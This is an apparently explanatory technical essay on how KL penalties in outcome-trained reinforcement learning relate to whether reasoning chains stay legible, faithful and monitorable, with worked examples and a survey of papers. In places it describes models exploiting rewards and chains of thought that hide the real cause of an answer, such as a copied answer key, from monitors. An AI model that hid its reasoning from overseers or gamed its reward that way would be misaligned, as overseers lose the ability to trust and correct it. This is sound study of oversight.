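# KL penalties toward a reference model and the legibility of outcome-trained reasoning

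## Training on final answers, and the model it starts from

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Many recent models write out long working before they answer a question, and developers train them to do so largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the responses with correct answers more likely. Because the program checks only the answer, the reward would stay the same even if the working turned from ordinary English into something no person could follow. That matters to anyone who hopes to supervise these models by reading their working.

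One possible remedy is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, a term in the training objective that penalizes the model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself. The earlier copy writes readable text, so staying close to it should keep the model's writing readable. The penalty is older than reasoning models, and engineers first adopted it for other purposes. Many have since removed it. Whether the penalty keeps reasoning readable is a separate question from whether that reasoning still reflects how the model reached its answer.

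### Four answers to one sum

Language models handle text in tokens, units about the size of a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, software draws one token according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the new token added to the text. The probability of the whole text is the product of these tokens' probabilities, so a model defines a probability distribution over all the texts it may write in reply to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions is called a policy, and here the policy is the language model being trained. The reasoning it writes before its final answer is its chain of thought.

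Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 6, and the policy produces four responses.

| Response | Chain of thought | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42. Together that makes 102. | 102 | 1 |
| B | 10 × 6 = 50 and 7 × 6 = 52. Together that makes 102. | 102 | 1 |
| C | 17six, 60 ok 42 ok, ja sum | 102 | 1 |
| D | 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42. Together that makes 112. | 112 | 0 |

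Response B contains two errors that cancel out, and C is barely English, but both get the same reward as A. D gets no reward because its last line is wrong, although everything before it is right. This training method, outcome reinforcement learning, rewards a response only for its checkable result, such as a correct number or a program that passes its tests. It is also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

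The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its developers explain in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that they rewarded correct final answers and did not constrain the content of the reasoning, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. A second reward, for format, went to responses that placed their reasoning between designated tags. Over training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its chains of thought were hard to read.

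The alternative is process supervision, feedback that distinguishes good reasoning steps from bad ones. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theoretical paper, defines it as a reward for each step, whereas outcome supervision gives only the total reward for the complete response. Process supervision would mark down both multiplications in B and give D credit for its first two steps. It is expensive because a person or another model has to judge the steps.

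*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a 70-billion-parameter model reached correct answers through wrong steps on grade-school word problems. Human raters checked solutions with correct final answers for wrong steps. After training on final answers alone, 19.8% of those solutions contained at least one, compared with 11.4% for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions, which the researchers count as a process-based method. The two models got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%, so checking only the answers would not have revealed this difference.

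The ratings were noisy, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if both raters had to object, and rise to 31.7% if one objection were enough. In the same study, when training on final answers started from the model that had already imitated human solutions, the rate of hidden errors was 12.1%, about the same as before that training. The training lasted at most five rounds, and much longer runs might have weakened the starting model's influence. Still, the result suggests that much of the behavior the reward doesn't determine comes from the starting model.

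Such hidden errors are a problem for the checker as well as the reader. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two kinds of supervision on harder mathematics. It identifies false positives as the main weakness of checking final answers, but notes that its dataset probably exaggerates them.

### From rewards to updates

An algorithm then uses those ones and zeros to update the model. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), that needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward a partly written response will earn. GRPO drops this network and instead compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt.

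The procedure samples a group of responses and scores each one. It then computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In outcome training, every token in a response receives that same advantage. A positive advantage raises the token's probability in its context, and a negative one lowers it.

In the group above, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so every token of A, B and C gets an advantage of +0.58 and every token of D gets −1.73. Training pushes the probability of the correct step "10 × 6 = 60" up because of A and down because of D, but it only pushes the probability of the false step "10 × 6 = 50" up. If all four responses had been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the group's rewards would not have changed the policy.

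Over thousands of problems, much of this evens out. False steps usually lead to wrong answers, so training on answers favours sound arithmetic on average, even though it credits individual steps without checking them. It favours readability less dependably, only to the extent that readable working helps the model get answers right. If the fragments in C lead to correct answers as often as the sentences in A, both earn the same reward on average.

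*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO with process supervision, in which a second model scores each step. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. The rest of the algorithm is the same, so outcome and process supervision differ only in the feedback they use.

GRPO discourages large changes to the policy in two ways. Clipping limits how much the policy can gain from moving a token's probability far from its value when the responses were sampled, usually only a few updates earlier. The KL penalty discourages divergence from a much earlier model, called the reference model. GRPO's original form multiplies this divergence by a coefficient β, which sets how heavily it counts against the reward, and subtracts the result from the objective.

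### The reference model and the size of the drift

The reference model is a frozen copy of the model, used to measure how far the policy drifts as its weights change during training. It is usually the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began, after an earlier stage called supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses.

The reference model can change during training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps without supervised fine-tuning first, and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. The stated reason is that a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and refreshing the reference leaves room for exploration while keeping training stable. Refreshing also changes what the penalty can protect. After the first refresh, the penalty kept the policy close to a model that had already trained on answers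 for 400 steps, rather than one fresh from pretraining on human text. If the policy's language had begun to drift by then, the new reference had the same drift.

The measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Here y ranges over every reply the policy might write to a given prompt, and π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities of that reply under the policy and the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), with each reply weighted by its probability under the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every reply and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

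Two tokens are enough to show how it behaves. Say the next token can only be "so" or "ergo". The reference gives "so" a probability of 0.9 and "ergo" 0.1, and training has moved the policy to 0.5 for each. The divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

If the policy had gone the other way, to 0.99 for "so" and 0.01 for "ergo", the divergence would have been only 0.07 nats. If the reference had given "ergo" a probability of 0.001, the divergence for the even split would have been 2.76 nats. The divergence is small when a policy drops one of the reference's rarer patterns, but large when it adopts a pattern that the reference almost never produces. This asymmetry is desirable in a guard against strange language.

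Swapping the two models in the formula changes the result from 0.51 nats to 0.37 in the first example. The divergence is therefore not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one, as Lambert notes in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The sum over all possible texts is too large to compute, so the training software samples responses from the policy, runs both models over them, and compares the probabilities the models assign to the sampled tokens.

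### Where the penalty came from

The idea of keeping a sequence generator close to its pretrained version goes back at least to *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016). Lambert's textbook traces the first use of the penalty to dialogue agents, but this paper is about melodies and molecules. The researchers trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, then used reinforcement learning to teach it rules of composition, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. A frozen copy of the original network supplied probabilities for each note, and the new network was trained to stay close to those probabilities. The share of notes in excessively repeated stretches fell from 63% to almost nothing. When the researchers trained on the rules alone, without the frozen copy, the network chose notes with an average probability of roughly 0.026 under the original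 model, which is what random choice among the 38 possible actions would give.

The molecule experiment went wrong in a different way. The researchers wrote a reward for valid, drug-like molecules, and found that the network could exploit it by producing the single letter N over and over, or long chains of carbon. They had to add further penalties by hand. The reward was a fixed, explicit formula that involved no human judgment or learned model, but the network could still exploit it because it did not quite measure what they wanted.

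Three years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied a KL penalty to dialogue in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They trained chatbots on a fixed set of past conversations, with rewards such as the positive sentiment in people's replies and the length of the chat. A chatbot trained this way cannot test new replies during training, and its reward estimates are least reliable for sentences unlike any in the set. The penalty steered it towards sentences to which a pretrained model assigned high probability.

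Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) established the penalty's familiar role in language-model training in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They had people pick the best of four continuations of a text, trained a reward model to predict those choices, and then trained a version of GPT-2 to score well on the reward model. They subtracted from each score β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for the continuation and the original model's, which on average equals β times the KL divergence.

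They gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's output varied. It also keeps that output within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful, since the reward model learned only from texts much like the original model's. In tasks where people judged style, the penalty was also part of the task's definition, since the researchers relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic.

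In a test without the KL penalty, the policy learned to write gibberish continuations such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The reward was the output of a classifier that judged whether a text was positive, and the classifier rated these continuations, on average, 99.97% likely to be positive. Adding a bonus for variety did not stop the gibberish.

In one accident, the penalty kept a model's language natural but had no effect on the goal the language served. A bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Together these changes trained the model toward the worst possible ratings while keeping its output in natural language. Raters had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing but fluent, sexually explicit text.

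The KL penalty was standard when GRPO appeared, and *DeepSeekMath* gives the usual reason for it, which is to limit over-optimisation of a reward model. That system used a learned reward model and set the penalty coefficient β to 0.04. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek did not use learned reward models, because it had seen them exploited in large-scale training, and relied instead on rules that check answers. It still kept the penalty, with β at 0.001. Other developers have dropped it, as in the training recipe DAPO. In *Lecture 10*, a 2026 talk, Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models have no KL term, and he considers verifiable rewards much less prone to over-optimisation than learned ones.

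For the answer itself, that seems right. Gushing adverbs can't sway a program that compares a number with 102, so the danger of drifting toward outputs that a reward model misjudges largely disappears. The third reason from 2019, keeping the text coherent, is harder to dismiss. The reward then covered style, and the penalty was meant to preserve coherence. Now the reward covers only the final answer, so the penalty may still be needed to keep the chain of thought coherent.

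## What makes reasoning legible, and how legibility is measured

Legibility is how well a given reader, human or model, can follow a chain of thought, so the same passage may be clear to one reader and baffling to another. Faithfulness is how well a chain of thought reflects what led the model to its output. Monitorability is how well an overseer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. A KL penalty most directly affects legibility, but people who want to supervise models need monitorability.

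### How the three properties come apart

In the 17 × 6 example, imagine that the prompt contains a line from an answer key that wrongly gives 112. The model writes "10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 52. Together that makes 112." Anyone can follow this, and it looks like a multiplication mistake. But if the model answers 102 whenever the answer key line is deleted, then that line was the real reason for 112. The chain of thought leaves this out, so an overseer checking it for copied answers would find no sign of copying.

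Another model writes "T60 u42 J102". Through training, T has come to mean "the tens, times six", u "the units, times six" and J "join them". If changing the 42 to 52 makes the model answer 112, the model is using this text to reach its answer, so the chain is faithful, but a newcomer would need a key to the symbols to read it.

A third model writes, "Ten sixes are 60. Faltan siete seises, que son 42. So the total is 102." Someone who knows English and Spanish can follow this as easily as reasoning written entirely in English, but someone who doesn't know Spanish has to guess the middle step from the numbers.

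Monitorability depends on both the monitor and the behaviour it is meant to detect. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, point out that a chain of thought can provide useful evidence even if it does not faithfully explain the answer. The chain of thought does not even have to be readable. If a model usually wrote "zk zk" before cheating on a programming test and rarely wrote it otherwise, a program that searched for that string would catch most of the cheating.

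Even when every sentence is clear, a reader may not be able to tell which ones mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped a model's solution after each step, had the model finish it many times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the solution included two similar-looking remarks about a possible error. The first was about the problem setup and did not change the model's chance of reaching its original answer. The second was about the coordinates of one point, where the model found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Capable language models trying to identify the important steps did better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of the best score the measurements would have allowed.

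### How reasoning becomes hard to read

Language drift occurs when a model's wording or word meanings move away from ordinary human language during training. It takes several forms, which come from different pressures.

Language mixing is the easiest form of illegibility to spot. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) shows a model working out in English that the least common multiple of 3, 4 and 5 is 60, switching to Chinese to look for multiples of 60 up to 100, then returning to English for the conclusion. Outcome training can reinforce whichever language tends to precede correct answers, and models do have stronger and weaker languages. When the researchers forced three models to reason about Hindi logic puzzles in Latin script, accuracy rose by between 44% and 115%. Without that constraint, models mixed languages most when the prompt was in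 neither English nor Chinese, and more as the puzzles got harder.

Compression saves tokens by dropping words, stacking nouns and clipping phrases. It needs some pressure on length, such as a penalty for each token. Plain outcome training may not supply any, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer as it trained. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) trained a small model to turn structured records of events into English sentences, with a penalty on length. Often a sentence was correct with or without an optional "that". In runs with no KL penalty, every length penalty they tried led the model to drop "that" over 98% of the time in the constructions it trained on. With a KL penalty, the shift was more gradual. People use both phrasings, and tend to keep "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, which is when it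 helps readers most.

A length penalty can shorten responses by removing reasoning the model needs. In one experiment in *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), training with both a length penalty and a KL penalty cut a small model's average response to grade-school problems from 78.4 tokens to 29.4 within 50 steps. Accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%, so some of the removed text had been helping the model answer correctly.

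Shifted word meanings are harder to notice because the sentences still look normal. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained small models on the answers to similar word problems. In one problem, John adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer who charges $100, less a 30% discount. A trained model wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100", subtracted $30, and correctly gave the grooming cost as $70. The problem never mentions the dog's price. Because the answer was still right, "the cost of the dog" can come to mean the cost of the grooming, as long as the later steps use the phrase consistently.

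Outcome training can leave repetitive loops and gibberish in a model's reasoning, although checking answers doesn't reward gibberish directly the way Ziegler and colleagues' classifier did. If a response repeats one check five times and then ends in the right answer, GRPO reinforces the repetition along with everything else. A loop that hits the length limit before reaching an answer gets no reward, so outcome training discourages only the worst cases.

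Sampling settings also affect legibility. In a later stage of training R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen, because higher values led to incoherent text. Some transcripts from frontier models also contain apparent gibberish, though readers can't tell from the text alone whether the model was using it.

### Counting words and asking a judge

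The simplest measure is the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* added this share as a reward to curb language mixing in R1. The English and Spanish chain above would score 0.58, because 7 of its 12 words are English (excluding numerals), even though a bilingual reader could follow all of it. The chain about the dog would score 1, and so would "These These These sound flowed instantly easily". The measure can detect language mixing, but none of the other problems.

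Wang and colleagues use a finer version. They identify the language of each line with a program, then compute the entropy of the languages' shares. The entropy is zero when every line is in the same language and highest when the languages are evenly mixed. It measures mixing but not whether the language is the right one, so a chain written wholly in German has zero entropy even if the user reads only English.

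*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) provides instructions for a language model to grade chains of thought on legibility and coverage, each from 0 to 4. The legibility grade reflects whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning unaided, in the language of the question. The coverage grade reflects whether the chain contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the answer.

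In their worked examples, the problem is to find the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. A full derivation in English scores 4 for both legibility and coverage. The same derivation in German scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. The single sentence "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" scores 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it skips the steps that lead to 25.

When the researchers encoded or scrambled good chains of reasoning, the judge's legibility scores fell, as intended, to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. On hard benchmark questions that five models from 2025 had answered correctly, average legibility was between 97.3% and 99.9%. That leaves little room to tell the models apart, and the differences are small enough that the choice of judge matters. With a different judge, the lowest of the five averages dropped from 97.3% to 93.6%.

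The same grading method can compare versions of one model. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training only for correct answers lowered average legibility by 2.1 points, and training only for faithfulness raised it by 1.5. These changes are small but consistent with the concern that answer-only training makes reasoning less legible.

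Emmons and colleagues grade only chains that end in correct answers, so their results do not show how legible a model's reasoning is when it fails to solve the problem. A strong judge may also fill in a missing step that would stop a human reader. High grades do not establish faithfulness either. If the stray answer key had given 102, the model could have copied it and written the correct working from response A, and both grades would have been 4. The researchers advise against using the grades as a training objective, since a model might learn to satisfy the judge without making its reasoning easier to read.

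### Testing whether a weaker model can use the reasoning

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether a weaker model could use a stronger model's reasoning, rather than asking for an opinion of it. This matters in practice because developers may rely on small, cheap models to monitor large ones. The researchers collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models answering questions from MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and the LSAT (the American law school admission test).

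For the main test they kept only problems that all 12 models had answered correctly. They cut each chain off at successive points, three sentences apart, gave the opening part to a weak model, and let the weak model finish the problem. The weak models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about one billion. The main score, first-order transfer utility, is the weak models' average accuracy over the whole range of cut-off points:

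$$\mathrm{FOTU} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mu(x)$$

Here X is the set of cut-off points, from 2% to 100% of the chain in steps of 2%, and μ(x) is the share of problems the weak models solve after reading the first x% of the chain. If they always solve a problem after reading more than half the chain and never after reading half or less, the chain scores 0.5. If they need the whole chain, it scores 0.02.

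Second-order transfer utility measures how evenly information is spread through the chains. The researchers recorded the point in each chain at which a weak model first got the answer right, then computed the entropy of those points. The score is low if the points cluster, as they would if a model always stated the answer in its first sentence or always left the decisive step until the end.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for shortness | First-order rank | Second-order rank |
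|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 7 | 6 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 9 | 4 | 7 |
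| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 | 2 |

Roytburg and colleagues go too far in concluding that the best-performing models rank lowest on transfer. They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer, but the overall ranks in the table give only about −0.17. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh on first-order transfer, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third on accuracy and came first and third on transfer.

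Length had a clearer effect. Longer chains transferred better, with a correlation of 0.68, and average length differed greatly between models, at 686 tokens for Gemma-3-12B and 5,716 for OpenReasoning-32B. Length does not explain the whole ranking, which still correlated at 0.73 with the original after the effect of length was removed. The ranking also held up fairly well when the researchers left out openings that already contained the answer, and the two weak models largely agreed.

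The researchers then had weak models read whole chains, some with errors planted by a larger model, and judge whether the answers were right. When Phi-3-Mini flagged a chain as wrong, it was more often correct if the chain came from a model with high transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.90 on mathematics and 0.82 on the LSAT. On the science questions, the relationship vanished after the researchers controlled for length. They suggest that the small monitors lack the factual knowledge needed to check those answers. They also tested three reward models, including one that scores individual steps. On problems that every model had solved, the scores had almost no relation to transfer utility, so feedback on each step doesn't automatically favour reasoning that a weaker reader can use.

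No people took part in this test, and a small model may benefit from text that a person would find tedious or baffling. A chain in Chinese could score well if the model can process Chinese. Sullivan and Koller's related test, in which small models predict an answer from part of a chain, has the same limitation.

### Why divergence is not legibility

KL divergence is related to legibility, but it can't fully replace these measures. Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the divergence between a distribution of human language and the model. Nobody has that distribution, so the divergence can't be computed, and they measure legibility as a stand-in. Clark and colleagues note that people find predictable words easier to read. They also note that larger language models often predict human reading times less well than smaller ones, so a word that a large model expects is not always easy for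 a person to read.

The KL penalty compares the trained model with the reference model and doesn't take into account who reads the reasoning. If the reasoning is in Spanish, the divergence is the same whether or not the reader knows Spanish.

Suppose the reference model writes its arithmetic in the style of response A, and training has taught the policy to write like this:

> Seventeen sixes, me hearties! Ten of 'em be sixty, and the seven left in the hold be forty-two. Haul 'em together and ye have a hundred and two.

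Most people would follow this text easily, but the reference model would almost never produce it. If the text is 40 tokens long, and the policy gives each token a probability of 0.5 where the reference gives 0.05, the log ratio is 2.3 nats per token, or 92 nats for the whole text.

Now take a chain made of stock phrases:

> Let's solve this step by step. First, we need to find the product of the two numbers. We multiply them carefully and check our work. Therefore, the answer is 102.

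A reference model trained on thousands of worked solutions could easily assign high probability to every sentence here. If the policy assigns them similar probabilities, the text adds almost nothing to the divergence. But the text contains no multiplication, so a reader can't tell where 102 came from.

The divergence can also grow when the reasoning has not changed. Suppose that after the same chain of thought, the reference model gives the correct answer, 102, a quarter of the time and the policy gives it 99% of the time. The policy's higher accuracy alone then contributes 1.32 nats.

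## What the KL penalty does to each token of reasoning

Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward after subtracting β times its divergence from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward r(y) over the responses y that the policy generates for a prompt. In outcome training, this average is the policy's success rate.

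### The charge for one token

Taking logarithms turns the product of a response's token probabilities into a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \sum_{t} \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_{<t} is everything before it, including the prompt. The KL divergence is the average of the left-hand side over the policy's responses, so training software can penalize each token by β times its log-ratio. In the usual setup, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the software applies this penalty at every token and the reward at the end of the response.

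Suppose the policy gives an odd token a probability of 0.5 where the reference gives it 0.0005. The ratio is 1,000, so the penalty before scaling by β is its natural logarithm, 6.9 nats. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the R1 paper, reports a β of 0.001 for R1-Zero, which makes the scaled penalty 0.007. With *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, it is 0.28. The reward for a correct answer is 1, so at the lower β, raising the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point more than offsets the token's penalty. At the higher β, the token would have to raise that chance by 28 points to offset it.

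When the policy gives a token less probability than the reference does, the token's penalty is negative, which raises the reward. If the only alternative to the odd token is an ordinary one, with a probability of 0.5 under the policy and 0.9995 under the reference, the ordinary token's log-ratio is −0.69. The divergence at this position is the average of the two tokens' log-ratios, 3.1 nats.

The reference's probability for a token depends on the text before it, which the policy wrote, so the penalty per token for departing from ordinary English can shrink as the departure continues. In the chain "Ten sixes are 60. Faltan siete seises, que son 42," the reference may give "Faltan" a very low probability. Once "Faltan" is there, more Spanish becomes likely under the reference too, and the next words may add almost no penalty. Loops work the same way, because language models tend to give high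 probability to a phrase that has already appeared several times. The penalty is largest where the text changes course. A private code incurs a larger total penalty if the reference cannot predict its symbols from the ones before.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training that has no answer key and rewards whichever answer most of the sampled responses give. A model could earn that reward by letting its reasoning collapse and always giving the same answer. The paper proves that such a collapse incurs a KL penalty that grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning. The proof assumes that a fixed fraction of the tokens each depart from the reference by some minimum amount, so it does not cover a change of language that incurs 7 nats at the first word and almost nothing afterwards.

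### Weighing the charge against the reward

Small per-token penalties add up over a long chain of thought. At an average KL of 0.05 nats per token, 10,000 tokens of reasoning total 500 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.5 at β = 0.001 and 20 at β = 0.04. PPO usually subtracts every token's penalty from the reward, so the full total offsets the reward of 1 for a correct answer. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* notes in its supplement that this may implicitly penalise length and stop responses from growing. Pressure on length also encourages compression, so a penalty meant to keep language ordinary might, in this form, push towards clipped phrasing, although unusual clipping would also increase the penalty.

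GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defined it, averages its objective over the tokens of a response instead of summing. The trade-off at each token is between its advantage and β times its divergence from the reference model, regardless of the response's length.

The reward term also varies in size, because GRPO uses advantages in place of raw rewards. R1-Zero's training sampled 16 responses to each question. If only one is correct, each of its tokens gets an advantage of 3.87. If 15 are correct, each token in those responses gets only 0.26. For a given β, the penalty is therefore weakest relative to the reward term when a correct response is rare, which is where training changes the policy most. When all 16 responses earn the same reward, their advantages are all zero, so only the penalty contributes to the update.

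The advantages within a group also sum to zero, so if fragments like those in response C lead to correct answers exactly as often as plain sentences do, the reward's pushes for and against the fragments will roughly cancel over many groups. The penalty always pushes the same way. A weak penalty can do little against a habit that helps the model answer correctly. It is most likely to work against a habit that makes no difference to the answer, provided the noise of training is not much larger than its effect.

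Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out what policy GRPO converges to. They concluded that at β = 0.04, then the default in Hugging Face's TRL training library, this policy may reflect mostly the reward and only slightly the reference.

### The ideal policy

Exactly one policy maximises the objective J. To find it, move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

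The denominators do not sum to 1 over all responses, so call their sum Z and divide by it. This gives a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective is now β log Z − β D_KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. So the ideal policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled.

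*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines the case where the reward is 0 or 1. Every correct response gets the same factor, e^(1/β), and every wrong one gets a factor of 1, so any two correct responses keep the relative odds they had under the reference model.

A reference might solve a problem once in a thousand tries, with 99% of its correct solutions in plain English and 1% in fragments. With β at 0.04, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of success by e^25, about 72 billion, so it practically never fails. Yet 99% of its correct solutions are still in plain English. As β shrinks, the ideal policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference conditioned on being correct. Sampling from the reference repeatedly and keeping only the correct responses would imitate this model.

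Without a KL penalty, the objective does not favour the reference model's mixture of fragments and English. A policy that solves the problem every time in fragments gets the same reward as one that solves it every time in English. In theory, any positive β, however small, makes the reference's mixture optimal among policies that always solve the problem.

The ideal also incurs only a small KL penalty. If the reference succeeds with probability p, the filtered model multiplies the probability of every correct response by 1/p, so the log-ratio is ln(1/p) for each response it writes. For p = 0.001, that is 6.9 nats for the entire response, regardless of length. Going from one success in a thousand to near-certain success therefore adds no more to the penalty than one use of the odd token above.

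For any policy that always answers correctly, the divergence splits exactly into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \ln\frac{1}{p} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{filtered}})$$

If such a policy has drifted 100 nats from the reference on this problem, success accounts for 6.9 of them. The other 93 come from changes that the reward did not require. Those changes may be legible, but they would include any needless strangeness in the reasoning.

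Under the ideal policy, no kind of response, however strange, can become more than 1/p times as common as it is under the reference model, where p is the reference's success rate. If the reference writes in a private code once in a million responses, the ideal policy would do so at most once in a thousand when p is 0.001, and at most once in 500,000 when p is 0.5.

The ideal policy preserves the reference's odds only among correct responses, so a style can still become more common if it tends to accompany correct answers. Suppose the reference writes in fragments 1% of the time and in plain English otherwise, and is correct 1% of the time when it uses fragments and 0.1% of the time when it uses plain English. Fragments then make up about 9% of the correct responses, and about 9% of what the ideal policy writes.

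This is as good as the penalty gets as an anchor for legibility, and the coefficients in use would in theory allow it without holding back success. Dymetman gives a formula for the β that leads to a chosen success rate μ:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \ln\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

A target success rate of 90% requires a β of 0.45 if the reference model starts at 50%, 0.23 if it starts at 10%, and 0.11 if it starts at 0.1%. Because the same β leads to different success rates on different models and problems, Dymetman suggests choosing the success rate first and computing β from it. GRPO's normalisation changes these formulas. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that under GRPO the success rate converges to a fixed point that depends on the starting rate and β and is always higher than the starting rate.

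### Why real training misses it

With a small β, the ideal policy scores only slightly higher on the objective than much stranger ones. A policy that solves the problem above every time but writes only fragments has a divergence of 11.5 nats, which is 4.6 more than the ideal policy's. At β = 0.001, that extra divergence lowers the objective by 0.0046, so writing in fragments scores higher than writing in English if it raises the model's success rate by half a percentage point. At β = 0.04, the gain would have to be about 18 points.

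The network may also be unable to represent the ideal policy. Keeping the reference's odds among all correct responses requires the right probabilities at every branching point, whereas memorizing a single correct response is much easier. Dymetman illustrates this with a tiny model that writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three and succeeds when the first token equals the last. The trained policy's choice of last token depends only on the middle one, so it cannot reproduce the filtered model. As β fell, the policy's success rate rose to nearly 1 while its entropy dropped from about 3.1 to 0.04, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model. At β = 0.2, the policy had already put 97% of its probability on three of the nine correct sequences.

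A real language model can look at all the preceding text, so its limits are far less crude than this. Dymetman calls the argument a qualitative prediction and does not guarantee that larger models behave the same way. But even a network that could represent the ideal has to learn it from a limited number of samples. GRPO can reinforce only the responses it samples. If it happens to reinforce one way of writing early on, the policy samples that way more often and has fewer chances to reinforce the others.

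Researchers call the result mode collapse, meaning that the policy concentrates on a few of the many responses that would work. Much of the interest in mode collapse concerns problem-solving rather than legibility. Models trained on verifiable rewards often become more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts.

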